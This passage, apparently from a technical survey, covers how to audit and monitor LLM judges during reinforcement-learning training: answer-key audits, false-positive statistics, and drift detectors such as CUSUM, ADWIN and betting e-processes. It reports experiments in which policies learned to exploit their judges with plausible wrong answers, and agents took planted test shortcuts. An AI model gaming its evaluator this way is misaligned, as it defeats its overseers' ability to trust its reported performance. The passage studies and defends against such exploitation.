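When a task has a known answer, a program can label every attempt right or wrong at almost no cost, so a team can measure the judge's errors at every checkpoint without waiting for a human audit. The team mixes these tasks in with the open-ended ones, has the judge score the policy's attempts without access to the answer key, and compares the judge's scores with the program's labels.

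The judge has to work under the same conditions on tasks with checkable answers as on open-ended ones. *VeriGraph* (2026), a system for training data-analysis agents, gives its judge the correct answer when there is one and uses a different prompt for open-ended research tasks. This is a sensible way to produce a reward, but a judge's accuracy when it has the answer is poor evidence of its accuracy when it doesn't.

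The team also has to decide whether the judge or the answer key supplies the reward on the checkable tasks. If the answer key does, the policy gains nothing by fooling the judge on those tasks, and the audit can miss exploitation of the judge elsewhere. It is better to let the judge supply the reward on the audit tasks and log the answer key's verdict with zero weight. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) similarly trains policies against deliberately faulty checking programs while an exact one scores every attempt. The policy then learns from a worse reward than the answer key would give, so the team may want to limit this to a small share of its checkable tasks.

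Many training pipelines discard prompts on which every attempt earned the same reward. If all eight attempts at a prompt are wrong and the judge accepts them all, its worst failure disappears from the data, so the team should log verdicts before filtering. Filtering also changes the mix of tasks. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that training on 70% judge-scored and 30% program-checked prompts failed, and warns that the mixture left after filtering is what matters. If filtering removes half of the checkable prompts and none of the others, a 70:30 mix becomes about 82:18.

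Answer keys and tests can be wrong too. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model trained against an imperfect checker earned increasing reward while its correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend. People should therefore review some cases where the key and the judge disagree, and a few where they agree.

An agent may pass a task's tests without doing what the task intended. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plant shortcuts in coding and terminal tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. If the judge accepts a trajectory in which the agent took a planted shortcut, the team has found a false positive without human review. However, planted shortcuts may be easier to recognise than those an agent finds for itself.

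### The number of wrong answers

Let a be the share of attempts that the answer key marks correct, and p the share that the judge accepts. The team needs four figures:

- **Judge–truth gap:** p − a.
- **False-positive rate (FPR):** the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts.
- **True-positive rate (TPR):** the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.
- **Discrimination:** TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

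The gap follows from the two rates:

p − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × (1 − TPR)

Wrong answers that the judge accepts widen the gap, and correct answers that it rejects narrow it, so the two kinds of error can cancel. If half of the answers are correct and the judge accepts 70% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, the gap is zero.

As with an anchor set, the precision of the false-positive rate depends on the number of wrong answers. A policy with 80% accuracy gives only 100 wrong answers on 500 tasks. If the judge accepts 30 of them, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the rate would have to rise from 30% to about 43% before the team could be confident that it had changed. Reducing one estimate's standard error to 2 points would take about 525 wrong answers, or 2,600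 tasks. If the policy improves to 90% accuracy, the 500 tasks give 50 wrong answers and a standard error of 6.5 points.

The gap uses all 500 answers, so its standard error is smaller, about 1.4 points if the judge accepts 95% of correct answers. But if the false-positive rate doubles from 30% to 60%, the gap rises only from 2 to 8 points. This 6-point rise is 2.7 times its standard error, while the 30-point rise in the false-positive rate is 4.5 times its standard error.

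Harder tasks help by producing more wrong answers on which to test the judge. A policy that fails half of 500 tasks provides 250. Several attempts per task help less, because the policy tends to repeat its mistakes. If 100 wrong answers come from four attempts at each of 25 tasks, and the judge's verdicts on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 40 independent answers.

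The false-positive rate can also rise without exploitation. Once the policy solves the easy tasks, its remaining errors come from hard ones, where the judge is also more likely to be wrong. To check for this, the team can compare the rates on tasks the policy failed at both checkpoints.

### The hidden-anchor audit

Zhou used this method, under the name hidden-anchor audit, on models that graded their own work. The hidden anchor is an answer key that the judge never sees, not an anchor set. The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the tasks came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and graded them without a key. DPO then trained it to prefer the accepted answers to the rejected ones. After two rounds, Zhou checked the model's verdicts against exact-match results on 1,319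 held-out questions.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The gap between them grew from 0.51 before training to 0.74, averaged over three runs, after it. In one run, the false-positive rate rose from 0.65 to 0.91 while the true-positive rate stayed at about 0.96, so discrimination fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

Most of this was exploitation. On a sample of 128 questions, a frozen copy of the starting judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 44% to 93%. The new false positives had wrong arithmetic, but they were cleanly laid out and on average shorter than the old ones, so a check for padding or odd formatting would not have caught them.

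To test whether the judge's reward was responsible, Zhou ran a control with the same data and algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. The gap changed by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by about 3 points, whereas rewarding the judge's verdicts raised the judge's pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. The control also supports using the judge's reward on audit tasks, because an audit of the exact-match run would have found no exploitation.

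The conditions were unusually favourable to exploitation. Zhou turned off the policy's reasoning and had it return a short structured answer, which kept accuracy low and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. When the 4-billion-parameter policy could reason, its accuracy before training was 84% and the gap after training was only 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers in that run, so the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept.

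The result also varies between runs. With Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, as both policy and judge, the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise significantly in the other two. One run without a significant rise is therefore weak evidence that a judge and policy are safe together. All the policies were small by current standards, and most runs lasted only two rounds.

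### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then changed how the judge reached its verdict on the trained policy's answers:

| Procedure | Questions | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Score the answer shown | 1,319 | 0.906 |
| Solve the problem, then score the answer shown | 128 | 0.719 |
| Write down an answer first, then accept only a match | 128 | 0.012 |
| Solve without seeing the policy's answer, then accept only a match | 1,319 | 0.010 |

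The ordinary grading prompt already instructed the judge to solve the problem independently. Repeating the instruction more firmly helped only a little. Requiring the judge to write its own answer before making any comparison nearly eliminated the false positives, even though the policy's answer was still visible. The sample of 128 questions contained roughly 90 wrong answers, so the false-positive rate of 0.012 amounts to about one mistake. Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 0.035 under the same procedure.

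Zhou concludes that the judge was anchoring on the answer it saw, and that making it commit to its own answer first prevents this. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may come from a stricter acceptance rule. A judge told to recompute can still approve an answer that differs from its own, whereas the commit-first procedure rejects every mismatch.

The fix also depends on a judge that can solve the task. Zhou's judge solved 93% of these problems. The policy was the same model with its reasoning turned off, and it solved about 20%. In most real runs the policy can reason too, and a judge of similar ability will often fail the same problems as the policy.

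An experiment on programming problems, with reasoning allowed, supports this concern. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge selected the one it preferred. When the model judged its own programs, selection increased the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share that passed the unit tests rose only from 0.27 to 0.29. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge.

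Zhou also took the training reward from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's accuracy stayed about the same. The method needs an answer that can be matched, which an essay or research report doesn't have. For such tasks, Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or executable tests, but has not tried this.

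### A judge that stayed close to the truth

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, logged the answer key throughout a run and found no such inflation. Both work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge. The judge, which has about 27 billion parameters, reads a maths problem and an answer, then gives a probability that the answer is correct, without writing any text. The researchers average this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", because the order can bias the result.

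They then calibrate it, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. With p as the averaged probability, the reward is

r = σ(1.036 × log[p/(1 − p)] − 0.556)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A p of 0.80 becomes a reward of about 0.71. The two constants came from 1,024 labelled answers by four other models, and the researchers froze them before training.

The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps of 256 answers each, or 25,600 in all. Throughout the run, the mean reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 held-out problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% from training on the answer key. Random rewards gave 72.8%, so the improvement came from the judge's reward and not from reinforcement learning alone.

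The judge's special design doesn't explain why the policy didn't exploit it. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained a policy against an ordinary judge with the same base model and calibration procedure. That judge scored less accurately, but its mean reward also stayed below the truth, by 0.09 to 0.13. Both judges were frozen and about 16 times the size of the policy, whereas Zhou's policies judged themselves. Size alone may not prevent exploitation, since a 14-billion-parameter judge accepted 77% of the wrong answers from Zhou's trained 4-billion-parameter policy. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each configuration once, only on maths, and for 100 steps, which may be too few for some exploits to appear.

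The calibration was worse when the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it mostly failed. The judge's mean probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. It gave a probability above one half to 9–10% of wrong answers throughout the run and to 65% of correct ones. Counting those answers as passes gives a pass rate of about 19%, close to the true 17%. Thresholding the scores can therefore hide an inflated reward, so a team should compute the gap from the scores that training uses.

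### Updating the judge on checkable tasks

Checkable tasks can also be used to train the judge. *Kimi K2* (2025) trains its critic first on preference data and then on the policy's attempts at verifiable tasks. The developers expect what the critic learns about correctness to improve its more subjective judgments. This is reasonable for factual errors in a research report, but it is less obvious why practice at recognising correct proofs would help a critic compare two short stories. The developers' account of the method doesn't compare the critic with one they left unchanged, and Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that the reports on Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 don't say whether the judge's scores are calibrated.

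*ExecuCritic* (2026) avoids this question by using the critic only on tasks with checkable answers. It trains a critic and a coding model on the same attempts, and the critic learns to predict test results, rank passing programs above failing ones and diagnose failures from execution records. Every program has tests, so the team can measure the critic's errors on the same kind of task the critic scores.

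At the other extreme, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) alternates between updating the critic and the policy for three rounds on open-ended tasks. The critic's reward favours critiques that are valid, specific and adopted by the policy. These tasks have no answer key to correct the critic, so a team would need human labels to tell whether an update had improved it.

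*Reward Engine* (2026) repairs an evaluator for tool-using agents when counterexamples expose a fault. It accepts a repair only if it passes a regression test on earlier cases, and it freezes the evaluator during use.

As with anchor items, the team should keep some checkable prompts, and preferably a whole subject, out of the judge's training. For example, it could train the judge on maths and code and test it on science questions. If the judge improves at maths and code but not at science, it has probably learned something too narrow to help with research reports.

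### From checkable to open-ended tasks

A low false-positive rate on checkable tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on open-ended ones, because the same judge can be good at one question and poor at another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared judges with expert labels on 292 web-agent trajectories. The judges that generate text had F1 scores of 84–90% when judging whether the agent had repeated itself needlessly, but 27–34% when judging whether it had caused unintended side effects. The gap is large, though only 19 trajectories had side effects and F1 tends to be lower for rare events.

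Judges of computer-use agents have a similar weakness. In *OSReward* (2026), 88% of the judges' errors were false positives, concentrated in long trajectories and in applications where results are hard to verify. The false-positive rate was 0.37 for trajectories longer than 16 steps and 0.20 for shorter ones. A team that measures this rate on five-step checkable tasks would probably underestimate it for 30-step open-ended tasks.

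Calibration doesn't always carry over either. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their constants on maths, then applied them to other subjects. The average difference between predicted and actual accuracy was about 5 points on maths and 14 on code, where the judge couldn't run the programs. Refitting on 100 labelled code answers reduced the difference on code to 9 points.

The policy's own accuracy on checkable tasks is an even weaker guide to its open-ended work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on different prompts and rewards. A copy trained on maths with an answer key scored 79.8% on MATH500 and had a 29.9% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Another, trained on chat prompts with a reward model, scored 79.2% and had a 61.2% win rate. A team that watched only maths accuracy would have seen almost no difference between the two. A language model picked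 the AlpacaEval 2 winners, so the size of the gap in win rates may not match human opinion.

A change in the judge's false-positive rate on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks better than the rate itself. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that training amplifies exploits that work on many prompts and suppresses those that work on only a few, because all prompts update the same weights. If a confident tone fools the judge on every kind of task, it should therefore appear in answers to the checkable tasks too. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments covered only tasks that a program scores.

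A policy can also learn to behave differently on tasks with checkable answers and tasks scored by the judge. Maths prompts often ask for the final answer in a box, which makes them easy to recognise. If an answer key determines the reward for boxed answers and the judge determines it for everything else, training will favour correctness on boxed answers and persuasiveness elsewhere, even if the policy has no intention to deceive. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a similarly exploitable reward, which the policy earns by claiming that a statement is derivable, or that a program is correct, whether or not the claim is true.

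To look for such a split, the team can write some checkable tasks in the style of its open-ended ones. It might ask for a two-page report on a question with a known numerical answer, then extract the number and compare it with the answer key. If the judge accepts 15% of wrong boxed answers and 40% of wrong answers in reports, the plain maths tasks understate how often it accepts wrong answers in reports. The untrained policy's answers in both formats provide the baseline, since the judge may have found reports harder to grade from the start.

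Human audits allow a second comparison, between the judge's false-positive rates on open-ended work and on the checkable tasks at each audited checkpoint. If the checkable rate goes from 10% to 12% between two audits while the open-ended rate goes from 20% to 45%, the checkable tasks no longer track the exploitation, and the team should rely on more frequent audits until it finds better checkable tasks.

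## Telling drift from noise in a stream of scores

Anchor accuracy, false-positive rates and audit results fluctuate between checkpoints even when nothing has changed, because the samples differ and the judge's scores are partly random. An ordinary significance test can account for this noise if the team runs it once. But during training, the team tests at every checkpoint and reacts to the first bad-looking result, which makes the chance of a false alarm much higher than the test's stated rate.

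Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of raising at least one false alarm. Successive tests usually share data, which lowers this chance but can still leave it far above 5%. In *Who Drifted*, Li simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the judge rescored one human-labelled anchor for every five items. After every rescoring, a rolling z-test at the 5% level compared the recent average gap between judge and human scores with its starting value. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of drift-free streams of assistant answers (from the dataset HelpSteer2) and 67% of drift-free streams of summaries (from TL;DR).

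A team could divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 240 tests, an alarm would then require a result about 3.7 standard errors from the baseline instead of 2. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm within 5%, but it is stricter than necessary when neighbouring tests share most of their data, and the team has to fix the number of tests in advance. The team also cannot rely on a single test timed to the start of drift, because that time is hard to predict. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the onset of reward hacking in coding runs varied substantially between training recipes and between repeated runs.

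### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

Sequential detectors accumulate evidence instead of starting a new test each time. The best known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. For each new value x, it updates a running total C:

C = max(0, previous C + x − m − k)

Here m is the normal mean and k is a slack, usually half the shift the team wants to detect. The detector raises an alarm when the total C exceeds a threshold h. Values near m pull C towards zero, while a lasting rise of more than k pushes it up. A second total with the signs reversed detects falls.

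The usual way to choose h and k is by average run length, the expected number of observations before an alarm (SAS describes this method in its software documentation). The average run length should be long when the process is stable and short after a shift. But *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that requiring a long average run length still permits early false alarms. If false alarms are equally likely at every observation, a detector with an average run length of 1,000 has a 21% chance of a false alarm within the first 240 observations.

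Suppose a team uses ten detectors to watch the judge's gap to human labels, one for each direction on each of five rubrics. To keep the total chance of a false alarm near 10% over 240 anchors, each detector needs an average run length of about 24,000 anchors. Suppose also that the gaps are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the team wants to detect a shift of 0.08. Then k is 0.04, and a standard approximation gives an h of about 5.3. With these settings, a detector needs about 120 anchors to detect the shift.

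When the distributions before and after the change are both known, CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for a given run length. *Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) notes that this delay is inversely related to the KL divergence between the two distributions. For normally distributed scores, halving the shift therefore roughly quadruples the delay. In practice, nobody knows the distribution after the change, and a CUSUM tuned for a shift of 0.08 can barely detect shifts below 0.04, because the slack cancels them.

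Page–Hinkley replaces m with the running mean of the stream so far, which is convenient when no baseline exists. But after a change, the running mean moves toward the new level. If the stream has 30 values at the old level and then rises by 0.08, with a slack of 0.005, the total climbs to about 4.4 (ignoring noise) and then falls again. The detector would never flag this change at the default thresholds in the data-stream library CapyMOA (50) or in Menelaus, another library (20). A team therefore has to set the threshold from its own drift-free streams. If the drift was already there at the first observation, Page–Hinkley has no earlier scores to compare it with.

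### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent values and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two means differ too much at any split, it signals a change and drops the older part. For values between 0 and 1, with n₀ values in the older part, n₁ in the newer part and n in total, the basic version cuts the window when the difference exceeds

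ε = √[ ½ × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) × ln(4n/δ) ]

ADWIN's setting δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step, so false alarms can still accumulate over a run. With δ at 0.002 and 120 values on each side, the difference must exceed 0.33 to be detected, which makes ADWIN almost useless for a few hundred anchors. With 10,000 values on each side, it can detect a difference of about 0.04. Versions that also use the variance need fewer values.

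ADWIN needs neither a baseline nor a guess at the size of the change. But after each time it cuts old values from its window, it compares new values only with recent ones. If a judge becomes slightly more lenient ten times, ADWIN may signal ten small changes, or just drop the old values, without measuring the total change. The team should store the starting average separately and compare it with the current one whenever ADWIN cuts the window.

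### The betting e-process

A third approach limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts and however often the team looks. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, developed tests in which a statistician bets against a hypothesis, and a growing fortune is evidence that the hypothesis is false. Li applies the idea to an anchor set. For a judge score and a human label between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

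g = (judge score − human label + 1) / 2

Let q be the starting judge's average g over the whole anchor set. The evidence for increased leniency, E, starts at 1. After each rescored anchor,

new E = old E × [1 + λ(g − q)]

The bet size λ has to be fixed before the judge rescores the anchor, and it can't exceed 1/q, because a larger bet could make E negative. A second process with a minus sign in place of the plus detects increased harshness.

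If the judge hasn't changed, g averages q, so each factor averages 1 and the bet is fair. The chance that E ever reaches a level c is then at most 1/c, by Ville's inequality. Suppose we stop the game the first time E reaches c. A fair game that starts at 1 can't average more than 1 when it stops, so E can reach c in at most 1/c of runs. This bound doesn't require normally distributed scores or a fixed end date.

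With five rubrics and two directions, ten processes share the false-alarm allowance. If the total is 10%, each process gets 1%, so its threshold is 100. Suppose the judge becomes more lenient by a steady 0.08, which is 0.04 on the rescaled gap. With a bet size of 1, E grows by a factor of 1.04 per anchor and reaches 100 after about 117 anchors. With one anchor for every five items, that takes about 590 items.

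Noise lengthens the delay because a loss and a gain of equal size don't cancel under multiplication. In the table, the rescaled gap is equally likely to be above or below its new mean, by the same amount in each case.

| Noise in the rescaled gap | Bet size | Average growth per anchor | Anchors to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4.0% | 117 |
| ±0.125 | 1 | 3.2% | 144 |
| ±0.125 | 2 | 5.1% | 93 |
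| ±0.25 | 1 | 0.9% | 487 |
| ±0.25 | 2 | −4.3% | Usually never |

In the last row the judge has shifted, but the evidence shrinks because the bets are too large. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) treats the betting strategy as the main influence on performance. Li sets λ to roughly the average past deviation divided by the average squared deviation, which lowers the bet when the stream is noisy.

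A long period without drift also delays detection. With noise of ±0.125 and a constant bet of 1, E falls to about 0.09 after 300 anchors without drift, and recovering that loss takes another 74 anchors once the judge changes. Adaptive bets lose less during this period, but they stay small for a while after the change because the average still includes data from before it.

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a general way to build change detectors from e-processes. One version starts a new process at every observation and adds them up, so some process always begins close to the change. This weakens the guarantee. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) proves that, with a threshold of A, the chance of a false alarm within m observations is at most m/A. Ten such detectors over 240 anchors would need a threshold of 24,000 for a 10%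 limit, compared with 100 for the simple version without restarts. Evidence grows exponentially after a change, so reaching the higher threshold takes only about twice as long. The restarts are therefore more useful in long runs than in short ones.

### Choosing the stream

A drift detector needs a stream of scores whose mean should stay within known limits when training goes well. Raw reward is a poor choice because it should rise as training succeeds. An alarm for rising reward would go off in every successful run, and an alarm for falling reward would miss runs in which the policy has learned to exploit the judge.

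| Stream | What a lasting shift shows | Suitable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Live judge minus human label, on anchors | The judge has changed on known examples | E-process, with the starting gap as baseline |
| Live judge minus frozen starting judge, on new outputs | Judge movement on the policy's current work | CUSUM with a baseline of zero, or ADWIN |
| Live judge minus human score, on audited outputs | The whole gap has grown or shrunk | E-process, because reviews are scarce |

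The second stream easily supplies thousands of values, but they are rarely independent. If the policy attempts each prompt eight times, the team should average the eight differences into one value, or the detector will count repeated evidence as new. For the third stream, a random sample of each checkpoint's outputs keeps the bets fair if the average gap has not changed.

An e-process is harder to use when the audit samples some strata more heavily than others. In the earlier audit example, one failure in the unflagged stratum counted as 47.5 trajectories. An e-process on weighted errors must place very small bets so that one such value can't wipe out its accumulated evidence, and small bets make that evidence grow slowly. Running a separate e-process for each stratum avoids the weights. Going from one stratum to two doubles the threshold, which adds only about 18 observations to the noise-free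 example.

Some teams may prefer a simpler rule, such as the one in *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which stops a run when a held-out quality score falls twice in a row. In a simulator, this rule stopped 99.3% of the runs with reward hacking and 1.5% of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the hacking runs and stopped 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levelled off at about the same point in both.

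The 1.5% depends on the simulator's assumption that a healthy run's score keeps rising, apart from noise, to the end. Real scores often level off. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row. With six evaluations per run, roughly the default schedule, the rule would stop about 52% of such runs. Stopping a run that has levelled off may do little harm, but the alarm wouldn't be evidence of reward hacking.

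There is some evidence from real training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking statistic to decide when to stop training Llama 2 7B. The resulting model had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than one trained with a KL penalty.

### Attributing an alarm to the judge or the product

Li designed *Who Drifted* for a company that monitors a product with an LLM judge. When the scores fall, either the product has gotten worse or the judge has changed, perhaps because its provider updated the model without notice. The system runs two monitors to tell which has happened.

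The main monitor tracks the product by combining a cheap judge's scores on every item with a strong judge's scores on a sample, like the prediction-powered estimates used for audits. For each combination of rubric and topic, a separate e-process tests whether the average strong-judge score has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level. Five rubrics and six topics give 30 e-processes, so keeping the overall false-alarm probability to 10% requires an alarm threshold of 300 for each.

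The anchor monitor is the e-process described above. The strong judge rescores a randomly drawn anchor at regular intervals, and a change in the product can't affect the result. The two alarms lead to one of three verdicts:

- **None:** neither monitor has raised an alarm.
- **Judge:** the anchor monitor raised an alarm before the main monitor, or no more than W items after it, or it was the only one to do so.
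- **System:** the main monitor raised an alarm and the anchor monitor did not do so within the next W items.

The guard window, W, is needed because a harsher judge also lowers the product's scores, so the main monitor can raise an alarm before enough anchors have been scored to show that the judge has changed. In that case, the verdict is right only if the anchor monitor raises its alarm before the main monitor or at most W items after it.

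Li first simulated a judge that became harsher by 0.25 at item 300 of 1,200. With 200 anchors, one rescoring for every five items and a W of 50, all 60 HelpSteer2 runs ended with the correct verdict. With 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 items, 48 of the 60 runs ended with the verdict "system". The median delay of the anchor alarm was 120 items in the first setup and 420 in the second.

A stricter scoring prompt, which was a more realistic test, lowered four of the five average scores on HelpSteer2 by 0.04 to 0.15 and all four on TL;DR by 0.10 to 0.23. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset, the product also became worse. With a window W of 50, 150 and 300 items, 29, 18 and 10 runs wrongly ended in "system" on HelpSteer2, and 5, 1 and 0 did on TL;DR. The larger shift made the anchor monitor faster, as the design predicts. A wide window delays every "system" verdict by up to W items,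 but it can't raise the chance of a false "judge" verdict above the anchor monitor's limit.

When both the judge and the product change, the intended verdict is "judge". The team then has to fix or recalibrate the judge before checking whether the product also declined. The main monitor is also weaker than the anchor monitor. When only the product became worse, the main monitor led to a correct verdict in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 TL;DR runs.

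### Detecting a real version change

The subtlest test was the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash described earlier, with its shift of at most 0.072.

| Anchors | Rescoring rate | Detected, HelpSteer2 | Detected, TL;DR | Median delay in items (HelpSteer2 / TL;DR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 20 | 7% | 7% | 660 / 810 |
| 150 | 1 in 8 | 62% | 38% | 652 / 516 |
| 200 | 1 in 5 | 100% | 83% | 498 / 555 |

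The rescoring rate probably explains most of the difference. In the 900 items after the change, the slowest schedule rescored only 45 anchors, while the fastest rescored 180. Even without noise, a shift of 0.072 and a bet size of 2 would multiply the evidence by about 23 in 45 steps, well short of 100. Li draws anchors with replacement, so a set of 50 could also have supplied 180 rescorings, but the experiment didn't test that combination.

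A larger anchor set is also more likely to represent other outputs, which matters because the e-process tests only the average gap on the anchors. If a judge update changes individual scores with a standard deviation of 0.2 but leaves the overall average alone, the average on 50 anchors will move by about 0.03, compared with 0.014 on 200. With enough rescorings, the e-process will detect a shift that exists only on those anchors.

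None of these runs attributed the version change to the product, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor detects only falls in scores. The stricter prompt is the better test of attribution.

Li also ran two other detectors on the same HelpSteer2 anchor stream, with 200 anchors and one rescoring for every five items:

| Detector | False alarms without drift | New model version detected | Stricter prompt detected | Simulated shift detected |
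|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-process | 3% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% | 65% | 100% |

The e-process figure is 97% here and 100% in the previous table, apparently because this comparison doesn't count alarms that came before the change. The z-test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of 60 runs. Page–Hinkley, with a threshold set on 60 separate drift-free streams, detected the new version no more often than it raised false alarms. On TL;DR it detected the same change 40% of the time.

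This is strong evidence against the rolling z-test but weaker evidence against classical detectors in general. The e-process had the exact starting average from the full anchor set, whereas Page–Hinkley normally estimates its baseline from the stream. A CUSUM with the exact baseline would be a fairer comparison, and by the earlier arithmetic it might be about as fast. The e-process would still have an advantage, because its threshold can be set without drift-free streams. Calibrating a threshold on such streams can fail. Li set the threshold of Shiryaev–Roberts, another classical detector, for a false-alarm rate of about 10% on the product stream, but the rate on new streams was 27%.

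The full setup cost 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every item. On the same scale, the cheap judge cost 0.125, the strong judge's sample about 0.30 and the anchors 0.20. A cheaper setup, with one anchor per 20 items and very light sampling by the strong judge, cost 0.21 but missed the simulated product decline in 95% of runs. These figures exclude the human labels, which both datasets already had. At Li's prices, scoring all 1,200 items with the strong judge costs less than two dollars, so a team that has to collect labels for 200 anchors will probably spend far more on labels than on judge calls.

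### From product monitoring to training

Li tested the method on product monitoring, where the judge is supposed to stay the same. In a training loop with a live judge, developers change both the policy and the judge on purpose, so several parts of the method need to change. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) cites related work on groups of agents, where fixed baselines may be inadequate when the agents learn.

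The judge changes with its first update, so an alarm for any change would tell the team nothing new. The team should test whether the change exceeds a tolerance. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) analyses a detector that treats any mean up to a limit as normal. If the team tolerates 0.03 of extra leniency, q rises by 0.015 on the rescaled gap. A shift of 0.08 then exceeds the limit by only 0.025 on that scale, and the noise-free example needs about 187 anchors instead of 117.

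The tolerance should apply to the total change since the start of training. If the team resets the baseline after every approved update, ten updates of 0.02 will each stay within the tolerance but add up to 0.20. Restarting the evidence after each alarm also uses up the false-alarm allowance. A team that expects to run five processes in succession can give each a fifth of the 10% allowance, which raises the threshold from 100 to 500 and adds about 41 anchors in the example without a tolerance.

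Developers also know when they updated the judge, so they don't have to infer the time of the change from anchors scored a few at a time. They can rescore the whole set at each checkpoint and run the paired test described earlier. With 20 planned checkpoints, raising the threshold from 2 to about 3 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The e-process is more useful for audits of new outputs, whose number and timing the team may not know in advance.

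Li's attribution rule doesn't work in this setting because, once a planned update has triggered the anchor alarm, the verdict will be "judge" even if the policy is also exploiting the judge. The team needs separate alarms for judge movement (live minus frozen score) and exploitation (frozen minus human score), and both alarms can be correct at the same time.

Li's main monitor checks for falling scores, but scores rise when a policy exploits its judge, and they rise further if the judge becomes more lenient. Both alarms therefore have to detect increases.

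If the policy and the judge share weights, as in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding models, the anchor alarm still shows that the judge has changed. But the team can't undo that change by restoring an earlier judge unless it separates the judge from the policy.

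## Limiting how fast the judge can change

By the time an alarm detects judge movement, the judge has already given some distorted rewards. A team can reduce the damage by limiting how fast the judge changes. It can update the judge less often than the policy, use a moving average of the judge's weights, penalise departures from an earlier judge, or retrain the judge each time on all the human data collected so far. These limits act only on judge movement, not on exploitation.

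The idea comes from older work in reinforcement learning. In 2015, DeepMind trained an agent to play Atari games with a network that predicted future reward and learned partly from its own predictions. Every update changed the targets as well as the predictions, which could make training unstable. DeepMind therefore computed the targets with an older copy of the network, called the target network, and refreshed the copy every 10,000 updates. Later agents used a moving average of the network's weights instead. *WARM* (2024) applied weight averaging to reward models, combining several separately trained models into one so that the training loop has to run only one.

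### How each limit works

The simplest limit is to update the judge once every K policy updates. This slows the judge if each update stays the same size, but if the team saves up K steps' worth of judge training and applies it all at once, the judge changes just as fast on average, in bigger jumps. Even then, the judge stays fixed between updates, so any rise in its scores between them must come from the policy or from noise.

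A moving average takes the reward from a smoothed copy of the judge. After each judge update,

new average = a × old average + (1 − a) × latest weights

Suppose each update moves the weights a distance v in the same direction, and let D be the distance by which the averaged weights trail the latest ones. Each update adds v to D, and averaging then removes a fraction 1 − a of the total, so the new D is a × (D + v). D settles at av/(1 − a), which is 99v when a is 0.99. The averaged judge therefore ends up about 100 updates behind the latest one and from then on drifts at the same speed.

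Averaging is much better at removing random variation. If the weights fluctuate independently around a fixed point, an a of 0.99 reduces their standard deviation by about 93%. Averaging also gives the team time to notice a bad update that shifts the weights permanently, because the average takes 69 updates to move halfway to the new position. These figures are only a rough guide to how the scores will behave, since scores don't depend on weights in a simple way.

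The calculation assumes that training continues from the latest weights. If each judge update starts from the averaged weights, the judge moves by only 0.01v per update. This does slow the judge, but the team could get the same effect by dividing the learning rate by 100.
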